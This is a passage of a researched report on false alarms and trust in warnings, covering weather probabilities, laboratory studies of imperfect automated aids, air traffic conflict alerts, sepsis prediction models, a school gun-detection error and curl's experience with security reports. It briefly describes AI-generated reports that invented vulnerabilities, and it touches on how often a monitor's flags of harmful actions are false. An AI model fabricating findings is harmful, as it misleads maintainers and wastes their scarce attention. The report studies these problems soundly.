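| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

When the chance of extreme cold was 24%, the treatment was clearly worth its price, but fewer than one in five students who saw the probability bought it, compared with three in four who saw only a forecast of 3°F. Those who saw the probability seem to have concluded that the extreme cold probably wouldn't come, which was true but not a good reason to skip the treatment. Nearly everyone bought it when told that the odds were 9.5 times greater than usual. But describing the odds this way also led two-fifths of the students to waste money at a 10% chance, so it persuades people more than it informs them.

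Each cell of this table represents only about 24 students, who each made the decision once, but the gap is far too large to dismiss. On ordinary nights in the same game, the students given probabilities made the best decisions. None of them received a recommendation. The obvious remedy is to give the small probability together with advice, as in the first road-salting experiment, but this game didn't test that.

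The problem gets worse with very small probabilities, and it depends on which event the number describes. A tornado warning might correctly give a 30% chance of a tornado somewhere in the warned area. The chance that the tornado damages a particular house is much lower, about 1 in 500 based on Cho and Kurdzo's figures for the average warned area and the average damage from an EF3 tornado. Both numbers are correct, but people would probably respond to them very differently. Ripberger and colleagues note in their review that people generally understand what "30%" means but are often unsure what it is 30% of.

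### Words, and people who want to be told what to do

Agencies often avoid the trouble with numbers by using words such as "likely" or "possible", but this mostly hides the problem, because different people read the same word differently. They also read it as a higher probability when the event is worse, so a "slight chance" of a hurricane sounds more probable than a "slight chance" of a shower. People often take "improbable" to mean about 1%, when an expert may have meant 10% or 20%. Words also make it easier for people to interpret a warning to fit what they already believe. Ripberger and colleagues recommend putting the number next to the word, as in "possible (20% to 30% chance)".

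A vague word also can't be calibrated. If a forecaster says a flood is "possible" and none comes, nobody can tell whether the forecast was good, even after a hundred such forecasts.

Some people don't want a probability at all. In 2013 Michael Walsh, a major general in the US Army Corps of Engineers, told a meeting of atmospheric scientists, "We need less data and more decision-level information." His request is reasonable for someone who has to decide whether to close a floodgate, and it is consistent with the experiments, in which advice combined with a probability did well. Heggli, Hatchett and colleagues, in *Visual Communication of Probabilistic Information to Enhance Decision Support*, likewise suggest that graphics showing probabilities should include the likely impacts and what to do about them. Designers of alarms for trained operators have tried a simpler compromise, using two or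 three grades of alarm instead of one.

### From student games to real emergencies

The students in these games played for a few dollars, and those in the weather experiments were about 19 years old on average. Ripberger and colleagues found that experiments on numerical probabilities rarely use samples that represent the US population. Craig's (2025) review of reviews on risk communication, *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, found that most of the reviews concern health and that North American and European studies dominate. This makes the evidence from Indian farmers especially valuable, though missing a phone call is very different from missing an evacuation.

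The difference in feedback may matter more than the difference in people. A student in the road-salting game saw 60 forecasts and their outcomes in one sitting. At the rate of warnings in the southeastern counties that Lim and colleagues studied, a household would need about 24 years to receive 60 tornado warnings. It could never check for itself whether the stated probabilities were calibrated, so it would have to trust the agency or judge by a few memorable cases. The farmers, who judged their service partly by its first five forecasts, are probably a better guide than the students to how households would respond.

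The time people have to respond also matters. People deciding whether to leave before a hurricane have a day or more to think about a probability, look at the map and talk to their neighbours, but someone woken by an earthquake alert has only seconds, and a siren can't transmit a number. These experiments give no reason to replace "drop, cover and hold on" with a percentage.

The games probably understate the value of probabilities in one respect, because everyone in a group faced the same costs within each game and one recommendation suited them all. In a real storm, a yes-or-no warning applies one threshold to everyone, even though a family in a mobile home should leave at a much lower probability than a family with a basement, and a hospital has to start moving patients before either family leaves.

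## Operators who work with alarms: what laboratory experiments found

A pilot or control-room operator can get dozens of alerts in a shift and often finds out within seconds whether each one was right. They therefore have a much better chance of learning how reliable the alerts are than a household in the Southeast that gets two or three tornado warnings a year. In laboratory versions of such jobs, false alarms usually make people slower to act on alerts. They can also make people distrust the system when it gives no alert, even if it never misses a real problem. But students who searched sonar images for mines trusted their detector about equally whether or not it was prone to false alarms, and American air traffic controllers showed no sign of ignoring true alerts at centres where more of the alerts were false.

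### Two tasks at once

In the usual experiment, a person does two jobs at once. One needs steady attention, such as using a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place. The other is to watch for occasional failures, such as a gauge leaving its safe range. An automated aid also monitors the gauge and sounds an alert when it detects a failure. The experimenters decide how often the aid is wrong and whether its errors are false alarms or misses.

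The joystick task helps to measure reliance. Someone who trusts the aid's silence can stop checking the gauge and concentrate on tracking the ball, so poor tracking while the aid is silent suggests that a person is still checking the gauge. Compliance is easier to measure, from how often and how fast people respond to alerts.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The safe range changed on every trial, and students had to work out in their heads whether the needle was inside it. A failure occurred in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. At the end of each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had been right.

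One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One caught all 40 failures but added 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told students in advance which kind of error to expect. The second and third columns of the table are calculated from the published rates at which students agreed with the aid.

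| Aid | Failures caught | Failures reported when there were none | Student's sensitivity (*d′*) | Response time, all failures | Response time after a true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 96% | 7% | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% | 30% | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 96% | 18% | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

The miss-prone aid affected students as theory predicts. Its alerts were always true, and students responded to them as fast as they did to the perfect aid's. But they couldn't assume all was well when it gave no alert, so they watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures it missed. Their tracking suffered, with an average error of 182, compared with 98 in the group with a perfect aid and 131 in the group with no aid.

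False alarms reduced compliance, also as predicted. Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with the perfect aid, presumably because they were checking the gauge first. They still mistook about a third of the false alarms for real failures, and they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no aid.

Students whose aid was prone to false alarms had an average tracking error of 243 before any alert sounded, the worst of the four groups, though not significantly worse than with the miss-prone aid. Their error was still significantly worse than with the perfect aid in trials where nothing failed and the aid stayed silent throughout. This is surprising if false alarms affect only compliance. The aid never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded, and they should have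 tracked as well as students with the perfect aid.

### The same pattern in simulated drone flights

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports experiments in which student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and monitored the aircraft's gauges with the help of an imperfect alarm. More misses affected only reliance (assuming all is well when the alarm is silent), while more false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance (responding when the alarm sounds), but the experiments were too small to establish this.

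In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of this work with 39 student pilots and tracked their eye movements. Each pilot faced ten system failures. The aid prone to false alarms gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone aid missed three failures and gave one false alarm. When pilots had little else to do, they caught every failure with any aid or none. The table shows how they did when a failure occurred while they were busy inspecting a target, and how much they watched the gauges in quiet periods.

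| Aid | Failures caught when busy | Response time when busy | Share of quiet time spent looking at the gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 13% |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s | 6% |
| Prone to false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 11% |
| Prone to misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 19% |

Busy pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges about 4 seconds after an alert, as fast as those with the perfect aid. Pilots with the aid prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look, then spent several more checking that the alert was true. Between alerts, they also watched the gauges nearly twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid, although their aid missed only one failure in ten.

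These are very large effects for three false alarms, especially as about three-quarters of that aid's alerts were true. Each group had only about ten pilots, so the percentages are imprecise. The experimenters had also told pilots which errors to expect, as Dixon and colleagues did with their students. Some of the caution probably came from that briefing, so neither experiment measures only what people learn from the errors.

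### Why would a false alarm make people distrust silence?

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. An operator who checks the gauge after a false alarm sees the error at once, but may not notice a miss until much later, if ever. People who keep noticing errors may decide the aid is bad without considering which kind of error it makes.

Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment with red and green cues, described earlier, was partly a test of this idea. Students learned after every image whether they had been right, so misses were as visible as false alarms, but only unreliable "threat" cues weakened trust in the other kind of cue. Visibility therefore can't be the whole explanation, although people may still pay more attention to errors that follow an alert. Wiczorek and colleagues also cite work by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced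 reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the share of true alerts. Reliance may be easier to weaken than compliance, whatever causes the distrust.

The sounds themselves could also be distracting. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the aid that was prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and eight for the miss-prone one. The experiment did not include an aid that gave 72 true alerts, so it could not test whether frequent interruptions would harm tracking just as much without distrust.

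Or the students may have been preparing for the next alert. With this aid, they could expect an alert in nine trials out of ten, always within the first 12 seconds, and it would be false almost half the time. The gauge took effort to read, so it made sense to look at it before the alert came. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because these students responded more slowly, not faster. But students could have looked early and still checked again after the alert, which would have slowed them down. If so, their poor tracking partly reflects low compliance with the coming alert and is weaker evidence of how much they trusted the aid's silence.

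Operators may also reasonably distrust an alarm's silence after frequent false alarms. If they don't know where the designers set the threshold, the false alarms could come from a low threshold, which would make misses rarer, or from a poor sensor, which would make misses more common. This explanation fits Dixon and colleagues' students less well, because they knew which way their aid was biased and saw 40 failures without a single miss.

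### An experiment in which more false alarms helped

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses, but Wickens and Colcombe's experiments with student pilots, the earlier example of moving a threshold, suggest the opposite. With the lower threshold, pilots were much better at telling aircraft on a collision course from harmless passes, with a *d′* of 3.38 compared with 1.89 at the neutral threshold. They also tracked better, with an average error of 245 instead of 274, though there was a delay of up to about a second in some conditions.

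The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Wickens and Colcombe used much milder settings. Even at the lower threshold, 72% of their alerts were true, compared with 56% for Dixon and colleagues' aid. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to systems in which most alerts are false. The size of the improvement is puzzling, since the aid was hardly more sensitive than before. They suggest that slower responses gave conflicts more time to become obvious. A different group of twelve pilots used each threshold, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

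Together, these experiments don't establish that false alarms are generally worse than misses. A moderate number of false alarms seems tolerable, and can be worth accepting to reduce misses, as long as most alerts are true.

### Responding to alarms as often as they are true

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of people matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. If 75% of alarms were true, these people responded to about 75% of them. The other 10% responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

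Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is usually a mistake when the alarms all look alike, even though it seems sensible. Suppose a share *p* of alarms is true, and an operator responds to the same share, chosen at random. Correct responses to true alarms then make up *p*² of all decisions, and correctly ignored false alarms make up (1 − *p*)². If *p* is 75%, the operator gets 62.5% of decisions right, but would get 75% right by responding to every alarm. If *p* is 25%, matching again gets 62.5% right, and ignoring every alarm would get 75% right.

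Maximizing the number of correct decisions is the wrong goal if a missed disaster is worse than a wasted response. Suppose each response causes a loss *C* but prevents a loss *L* if the alarm is true, which has probability *p*. Responding is better on average if *pL* is greater than *C*. If the operator can't tell true alarms from false ones, this comparison is the same for every alarm, so the best policy is to respond to all or none. Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is especially bad when true alarms are rare but serious. In the monitor example from the start, an operator who responds to 8% of alerts because 8% are true would deal with about seven of the 90 harmful actions that the monitor flags.

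The advice changes if operators have other information about whether an alert is true. A controller who responds to 60% of alerts may be picking out the true ones by glancing at the radar, which is much better than responding to a random 60%. Responding to some alerts and ignoring others also makes sense while an operator is still learning how accurate the alarm is.

An average can also look like matching when some people follow nearly all the alerts and others nearly none, as happened in Schuler and Yang's experiment. On average, participants followed 29% of alerts without checking in the first quarter and 54% in the last, closer to the 70% of alerts that were true. They were less evenly split over the silences, which were right 84% of the time. By the end, 20 of the 41 participants almost always trusted the silences without checking, up from eight, and only six almost never did.

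People complied more after experiencing the aid's false alarms, the reverse of a cry-wolf effect. Schuler and Yang hadn't told participants how accurate the aid was, and many started out very cautious. With practice, they spent less time checking and tracked better, and their scores for detecting threats held steady.

People can also rely too little on a very good aid. In two of Wiczorek and colleagues' groups, someone who followed every cue without looking at the image would have had a *d′* of 3.03. The students, who saw both the cue and the image, averaged 2.39 in their final block, so using their own judgement made their results worse.

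### Is an aid that is right less than 70% of the time worse than none?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments to estimate how reliable an aid has to be, with reliability defined as the share of all cases the aid gets right. According to Schuler and Yang, they concluded that an aid with a reliability below about 70% may not be worth using. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold nearer 75% and add that people often keep using an aid below it, even when they would do better to ignore it.

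Relying on a flawed aid isn't necessarily foolish. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, report Wickens and Dixon's argument that busy operators do so knowingly, to save attention for other tasks. A pilot may accept missing a few gauge failures to fly better. The aid's value then depends on how much each task matters.

Alberdi and colleagues also describe how an aid can harm the performance of people who don't trust it at all. Examining and dismissing false prompts leaves them less time to search for problems the aid didn't flag. A more sensitive aid can therefore lead people to miss more problems if it also produces more false prompts.

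The 70% figure is a reasonable rule of thumb for experiments like the one it came from, in which failures are common. It is almost useless for rare events, because a monitor can be right 99% of the time even though 92% of its alerts are false, as in the earlier example.

The figure also doesn't account for how well people do without help. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 people look for naval mines in sonar images, with and without a detector that was right 83% of the time. Participants were 70% accurate in their first block without the detector and 84% accurate in their second. With the detector they scored 81–82%, so an aid well above the supposed threshold gave practised participants no benefit.

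### When one bad alarm spoils the others

A cockpit or control room has many alarms, and operators may not judge each one separately. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013) describes how, in a simulated aviation task, false alarms and misses can have contagious effects on compliance and reliance. If trust spreads this way, one bad sensor can make people respond less to good ones.

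Distrust of one automated system seems to spread only partly to others. In simulated searches of an office building with several robots, people adjusted their trust in each robot to its own record, but working with a mix of good and bad robots still biased their judgement.

False alarms from an automated system may also reduce people's trust in their human teammates. In a 2023 experiment, 50 students searched for mines with advice from an automated detector and a supposed human teammate, whose answers the experimenters had programmed. The detector was right about 70% of the time. For half the students, most of its errors were false alarms, and for the other half, most were missed mines. The two groups trusted the detector equally, but the false-alarm group trusted the teammate less, even though the teammate performed equally well in both groups. This difference only just reached statistical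 significance. Another plausible explanation is that students whose detector mostly missed mines noticed the teammate finding them and so trusted the teammate more.

Adding an alarm that catches a few extra problems could still make a control room less safe if its false alarms make people respond less to the existing alarms. These experiments are too few to show how large this effect is.

### Alarms that state how sure they are

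A likelihood alarm has more than one level, such as amber for "possible conflict" and red for "conflict". It could make false alarms less disruptive by letting busy operators put off the doubtful alerts and respond immediately to the serious ones. Results for operators are mixed, although probabilities usually improved decisions in the experiments on public forecasts.

Wickens and Colcombe compared an ordinary alert with a three-level one and found no general benefit. At the neutral threshold, pilots tracked slightly worse with the three-level alert (average error 282) than with the ordinary one (265). At the lower threshold, the extra level made them less accurate when tracking was difficult.

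The amber alert may have been too uninformative to help. At the neutral threshold, 57% of all passing aircraft were on a conflict course, compared with 81% after a red alert, 48% after an amber alert and 28% when there was no alert. The amber alert therefore interrupted pilots but gave them almost no information. This was by design, because amber covered only the near misses and near hits that were hardest to judge. An amber alert that meant a 30% chance of a rare event would be far more useful.

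Other experiments that Wickens and Colcombe review had better results. Sorkin and colleagues found in 1988 that a likelihood alarm improved responses to the alarmed task when the tracking task was hard, though it didn't improve tracking. St. John and Manes found that a likelihood alarm made people more accurate at a search task, but the people in their study had no second task.

People pay attention to an aid's stated confidence. Spain and Bliss gave 41 people advice from an aid with a stated confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%, and described the aid as either an expert or a novice. The more confident the advice, the more often people reported targets that weren't there. They were also more willing to follow a confident expert than a confident novice. In Tatasciore et al. (2024), people relied less on an aid when its stated confidence was low. They rejected more of its bad advice but also more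 of its good advice, and worked more slowly, so stating the confidence had no net effect.

Stating how likely a warning is to be right therefore changes what people do, but it helps only if they respond by the right amount. The students in the road-salting game had time to think about the probability, and it was their main evidence. Operators have little time and can often see the raw data, so an extra level of alarm may not be worth the attention it takes.

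### Experiments and workplaces with no cry-wolf effect

In Knocton and colleagues' mine-detection experiment, the detector wrongly flagged 12% of mine-free images in one block and 24% in another, with the same overall accuracy in both. People's trust in the detector did not differ significantly between the blocks. Participants who didn't know the false positive rate were slightly more willing to report a mine in the 24% block, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. Telling people the rate removed this shift and raised their trust in both blocks.

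This was a mild test, because even at the higher setting 79% of the detector's flags were correct. Participants also got no feedback during these blocks, and as novices they could easily mistake a false alarm for a real mine and so learn nothing from the error. The 2023 experiment used more false alarms but likewise gave no feedback while the detector was in use. Trust in the detector fell by about the same amount whether its errors were mostly false alarms or mostly misses.

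A recent driving study, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026), found that people ignored warnings altogether. It measured how quickly licensed drivers spotted hazards, such as a car pulling out, in short dashcam videos. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and 80% of the videos came with a warning tone. Here the tone did help, even when it sounded a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared. The earliest tones, half a second before the hazard, helped most.

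The second experiment included 48 other drivers. Only half the videos contained a hazard, and some tones were false alarms. The tones were right 80% of the time for one group and only 50% for the other, so for the second group they carried no information. Neither group spotted hazards faster or more accurately with a tone than without one. In a statistical comparison, the data were 12 to 19 times more probable if the tones had no effect than if they had one.

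The drivers who got useless tones were right to ignore them. Those who got the better tones failed to use some useful information, and Song and Wolfe suggest that false alarms were the reason. Even the better system gave 20 false alarms in one session, whereas earlier driving studies that found people more tolerant had used eight or fewer. Song and Wolfe propose that people may stop relying on a warning after a certain number of false alarms, whatever percentage of the warnings are false.

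But other things changed between the experiments too. In the first, drivers knew that a hazard was coming and needed the tone only to know when. In the second, they had to decide whether there was a hazard. They were also watching the screen closely and found over 90% of the hazards without help, which left little room for improvement. A warning might help more when a driver is tired and looking at a map. Song and Wolfe cite simulator studies in which drivers tolerated "unnecessary" alarms, whose cause they could see, better than alarms with no visible cause. Coastal residents seem to forgive hurricane warnings that end in near misses for much the same reason.

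The best evidence from real work comes from air traffic control, where a conflict alert tells a controller that two aircraft may be about to come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records of 495 such alerts. Overall, 45% were false, with rates from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts without a response, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. An earlier version of the analysis, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), also found that aircraft did not lose safe separation more often at facilities with higher false alert rates.

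Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were watching the radar themselves and used the alert as a backup, so they had much less need to trust it than a pilot busy with another task. The cry-wolf effect might still appear in conflicts that controllers have trouble seeing. In those conflicts, controllers relied on the system more but complied with its alerts less.

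The comparison covers only a handful of facilities, and a difference between 28% and 58% false alerts may be too small to reveal a modest effect. Many controllers work with worse systems. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that in the United States, 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was flying too low were nuisance alerts. In West African airspace, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over eleven months as false. A controller there would have seen at most about two true alerts a year, and the American result gives little reason to expect a quick response to them.

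## AI alerts at work in hospitals, schools and software security

An air traffic controller can check an alert by looking at the radar, but checking an AI system's alert may take a blood test, a police search or a day of reading code. People who get many of these alerts can't check them all with equal care.

Most patients flagged by the best-known hospital alert for sepsis don't have sepsis. Whether such alerts improve treatment may depend on whether somebody is assigned to act on them. In Maryland, police handcuffed a pupil over an alert that school safety staff had already cancelled. Evidence on whether lost trust returns is rare, but some comes from curl, a widely used piece of internet software. So many AI-written reports described invented security flaws that the project stopped paying for reports in January 2026. By April its lead developer considered the reports good, but their number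 kept growing, and the project refused all of them in July.

### How often sepsis alerts are right

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The model sent alerts for 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 sepsis cases, according to a summary by NHLBI, a US government health institute. Only 12% of the alerts were true, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. That is about 840 true alerts and 6,100 false ones.

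Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To make the results comparable, the researchers set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old version. The table shows how much the four systems differed.

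| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis who were flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis | High scores followed by sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 3% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 4% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 5% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 5% |

MetroHealth's sepsis alerts were more accurate than Michigan's because the model wrongly flagged far fewer patients at MetroHealth. This was true even though sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, which would tend to make alerts less accurate. Michigan's data came from a large specialist hospital, where many patients are seriously ill for other reasons and are presumably harder to tell from patients with sepsis.

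The last column is closer to what a nurse experiences, because the model rescores every patient every 15 minutes and can issue many alerts for the same patient. When every alert is counted, a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one cuts the number sharply but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate, and it could hide a true alert that comes soon after a false one.

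The model misses more cases than the 60% figure suggests. In the first hour, it gives no usable score without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught only about 42% of cases there in advance.

Clinicians' responses can also affect how accurate the alerts look. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to do both for a doubtful case, that can help a false alarm get recorded as correct. If doctors ignore an alert and never treat the patient, the alert counts as false even if the patient had sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the first problem but found that recorded sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new model arrived,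 which suggests the distortion was small.

### What clinicians did with the alerts

Most research on these systems measures only their accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of alerts in emergency care, found that only three of its eleven studies examined how the alerts affected real patients' care. The few trials that did so had conflicting results.

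*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* reports a hospital trial that switched on an alert for septic shock at different sites in random order. Clinicians could see the alert, but on average it didn't change what they did. The share of patients who got early treatment was 39.0% with the alert and 38.9% without it, and the time to antibiotics didn't materially change.

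*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes two other randomized studies that found improvements. In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. An emergency department elsewhere combined a flag in the patient's record with an automatic message to a pharmacist, and the median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3.

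The pharmacist may be the reason for the larger effect. When a flag appears on a screen, a busy doctor has to decide whether to respond, while a message to a pharmacist gives a second person a specific job. At another hospital, an alert for patients who were getting worse for any reason called a nurse and a doctor to a short meeting. Among patients near the alert threshold, the alert and meeting together lowered the share who later needed more intensive care by about 10 percentage points. But these studies differ in their patients and models as well as in what the alert triggered. A fair test would give the same alert to two groups of wards and assign someone to act on it in only one group.

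The most frequently cited success is TREWS, a sepsis alert system developed at Johns Hopkins University that asks clinicians to confirm or dismiss each alert. In a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. Their first antibiotic order also came nearly two hours sooner, according to the AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*.

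Patients did better when clinicians responded quickly, but this doesn't show that the alert was the cause, because the response wasn't assigned at random. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly when the signs of sepsis are obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could improve a patient's chances without the alert. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 22 emergency-department studies that links sepsis alerts with 19% lower mortality, but this too is an association.

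These studies compare care with and without alerts, or fast and slow responses to them. None tests for a cry-wolf effect, in which doctors respond more slowly after a run of false alerts. In the trial that found no benefit, doctors may have ignored alerts they distrusted, or they may have already spotted the sepsis themselves.

### Complaints of fatigue

Much evidence shows that clinicians find sepsis alerts tiring, but much less shows that fatigue changes how they treat patients. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused Epic's alerts after nurses reported that there were too many, according to EHRIntelligence. The nurses were probably right about the number of alerts, because a study of 24 American hospitals found that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% around the arrival of COVID-19. But the study did not measure how clinicians responded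 to the alerts, and one of the researchers said that it did not quantify alert fatigue (Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). Michigan later turned the alerts back on and now uses the second version.

*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) surveyed junior doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital about an older sepsis alert based on fixed rules, not machine learning. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 50 complained of too many alerts and alert fatigue. Of the 67 who found the alert or its companion tool unhelpful, 59 supported turning the alert off temporarily. Only 14% of invited doctors responded, and those with complaints were probably more likely to respond.

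Three-quarters of the 67 doctors said the alert fired for patients who clearly didn't have sepsis, and 69% said it fired for patients they were already treating for it. Alerts for patients already being treated are correct but give the doctor nothing to do. A more accurate model would still produce them, and might produce more. One popular suggestion was a button for "patient already being treated."

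Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to a frequently repeated figure. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, presents the figure as a sign of alert fatigue. It also appears in AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*, which promotes a competing tool. Even if the figure is right, clicking "acknowledge" is a poor measure of response, because a doctor may examine the patient and never click, or click only to clear the screen.

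### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software called Omnilert that looks for guns in the video from more than 7,000 cameras. Trained safety staff review each alert and either confirm it, which brings in the police, or cancel it. On 20 October 2025 the software mistook a pupil's crisp packet for a gun outside Kenwood High School. The official statement, printed in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*, gives the times:

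- **7:04 pm.** The system issued an alert.
- **7:05–7:06 pm.** Two school safety officials and a school-safety specialist from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 pm.** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station because it was after hours.
- **7:23 pm.** The first police officer arrived, responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon."

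Police drew their guns on the pupil, handcuffed him and searched him, as The Banner reported. They found only the packet.

The review step worked within two minutes, but it didn't control who acted on the alert. Principals and other staff received both alerts and cancellations, supposedly for information only. It is unclear from the statement whether the principal had seen the cancellation. Someone in the police department had helped to cancel the alert, yet other officers were on their way to the school 17 minutes later.

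The uncertainty also disappeared as people passed the message on. The alert meant that software had found something gun-shaped in an image. By the time officers arrived, they had a report of a person with a weapon, which sounded like a witness account. They pointed guns at a teenager. Body-camera footage shows them second-guessing the alert afterwards, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*.

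This is the reverse of a cry-wolf effect, because people acted on an alert that they had good reason to ignore. A principal who ignores a true gun alert could be responsible for deaths, so even a very doubtful one may seem worth reporting. The embarrassment at Kenwood doesn't seem to have quickly changed how people respond. A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert led police to move pupils at nearby Parkville High School and search the building "out of an abundance of caution," according to *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun shuts down another school*. They found no threat. This one search shows that police were still responding to alerts, but not that they trusted the system as much as before.

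Officials promised reminders about the procedure and told principals to take concerns to a safety director. Stevens reported in the AFRO newspaper that staff would also get new training. These changes may prevent another cancelled alert from reaching the police, but they don't reduce false alerts. The company said the system had "functioned as intended," because it is meant to pass possible threats to human reviewers.

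The official statement does not give the numbers of confirmed and cancelled alerts, which are needed to judge how often the system is wrong. But there are so many cameras that if each produced just one false gun alert every ten years, the reviewers would get about two a day. Real guns surely appear on school cameras much less often than that. The same problem affects software that scans pupils' messages for threats, because pupils write far more jokes, song lyrics and homework than threats. Misses are even harder to count, because a hidden gun sets off no alert and may never be found.

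### How curl lost patience with AI reports

Curl transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, so a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit, could do a great deal of damage. For years the project paid rewards, called bug bounties, to people who reported vulnerabilities.

In September 2025, curl's seven-person security team received three or four reports a week and usually sent a first reply within an hour, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer. Most reports were wrong even then, and a growing number were AI-written fabrications, which programmers call slop. One example in Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) described a crash that never happened in a function that didn't exist.

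To keep these reports out, the curl team asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. The team also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little, according to the Linux news site LWN. Curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026 and the next day left HackerOne, the website that had handled the reports.

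Even at this low point, Stenberg did not think all AI reports were bad. Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, quotes a news article saying Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. The difficulty was finding them among the invented ones.

### Better reports, and too many of them

The reports improved quickly. Curl returned to HackerOne in March, and Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) said in April that slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, at or above its 2024 level. The table shows how curl's response changed as reports became better and more numerous.

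| Time | Reports received | Quality | Curl's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week | Most not real security problems | First reply within an hour |
| January–February 2026 | Large amounts of slop | Many invented | Ends bounty and leaves HackerOne |
| March–April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% real vulnerabilities | Returns to HackerOne without a bounty |
| May–July 2026 | More than one a day | "Way higher than ever before" | Refuses all reports in July |
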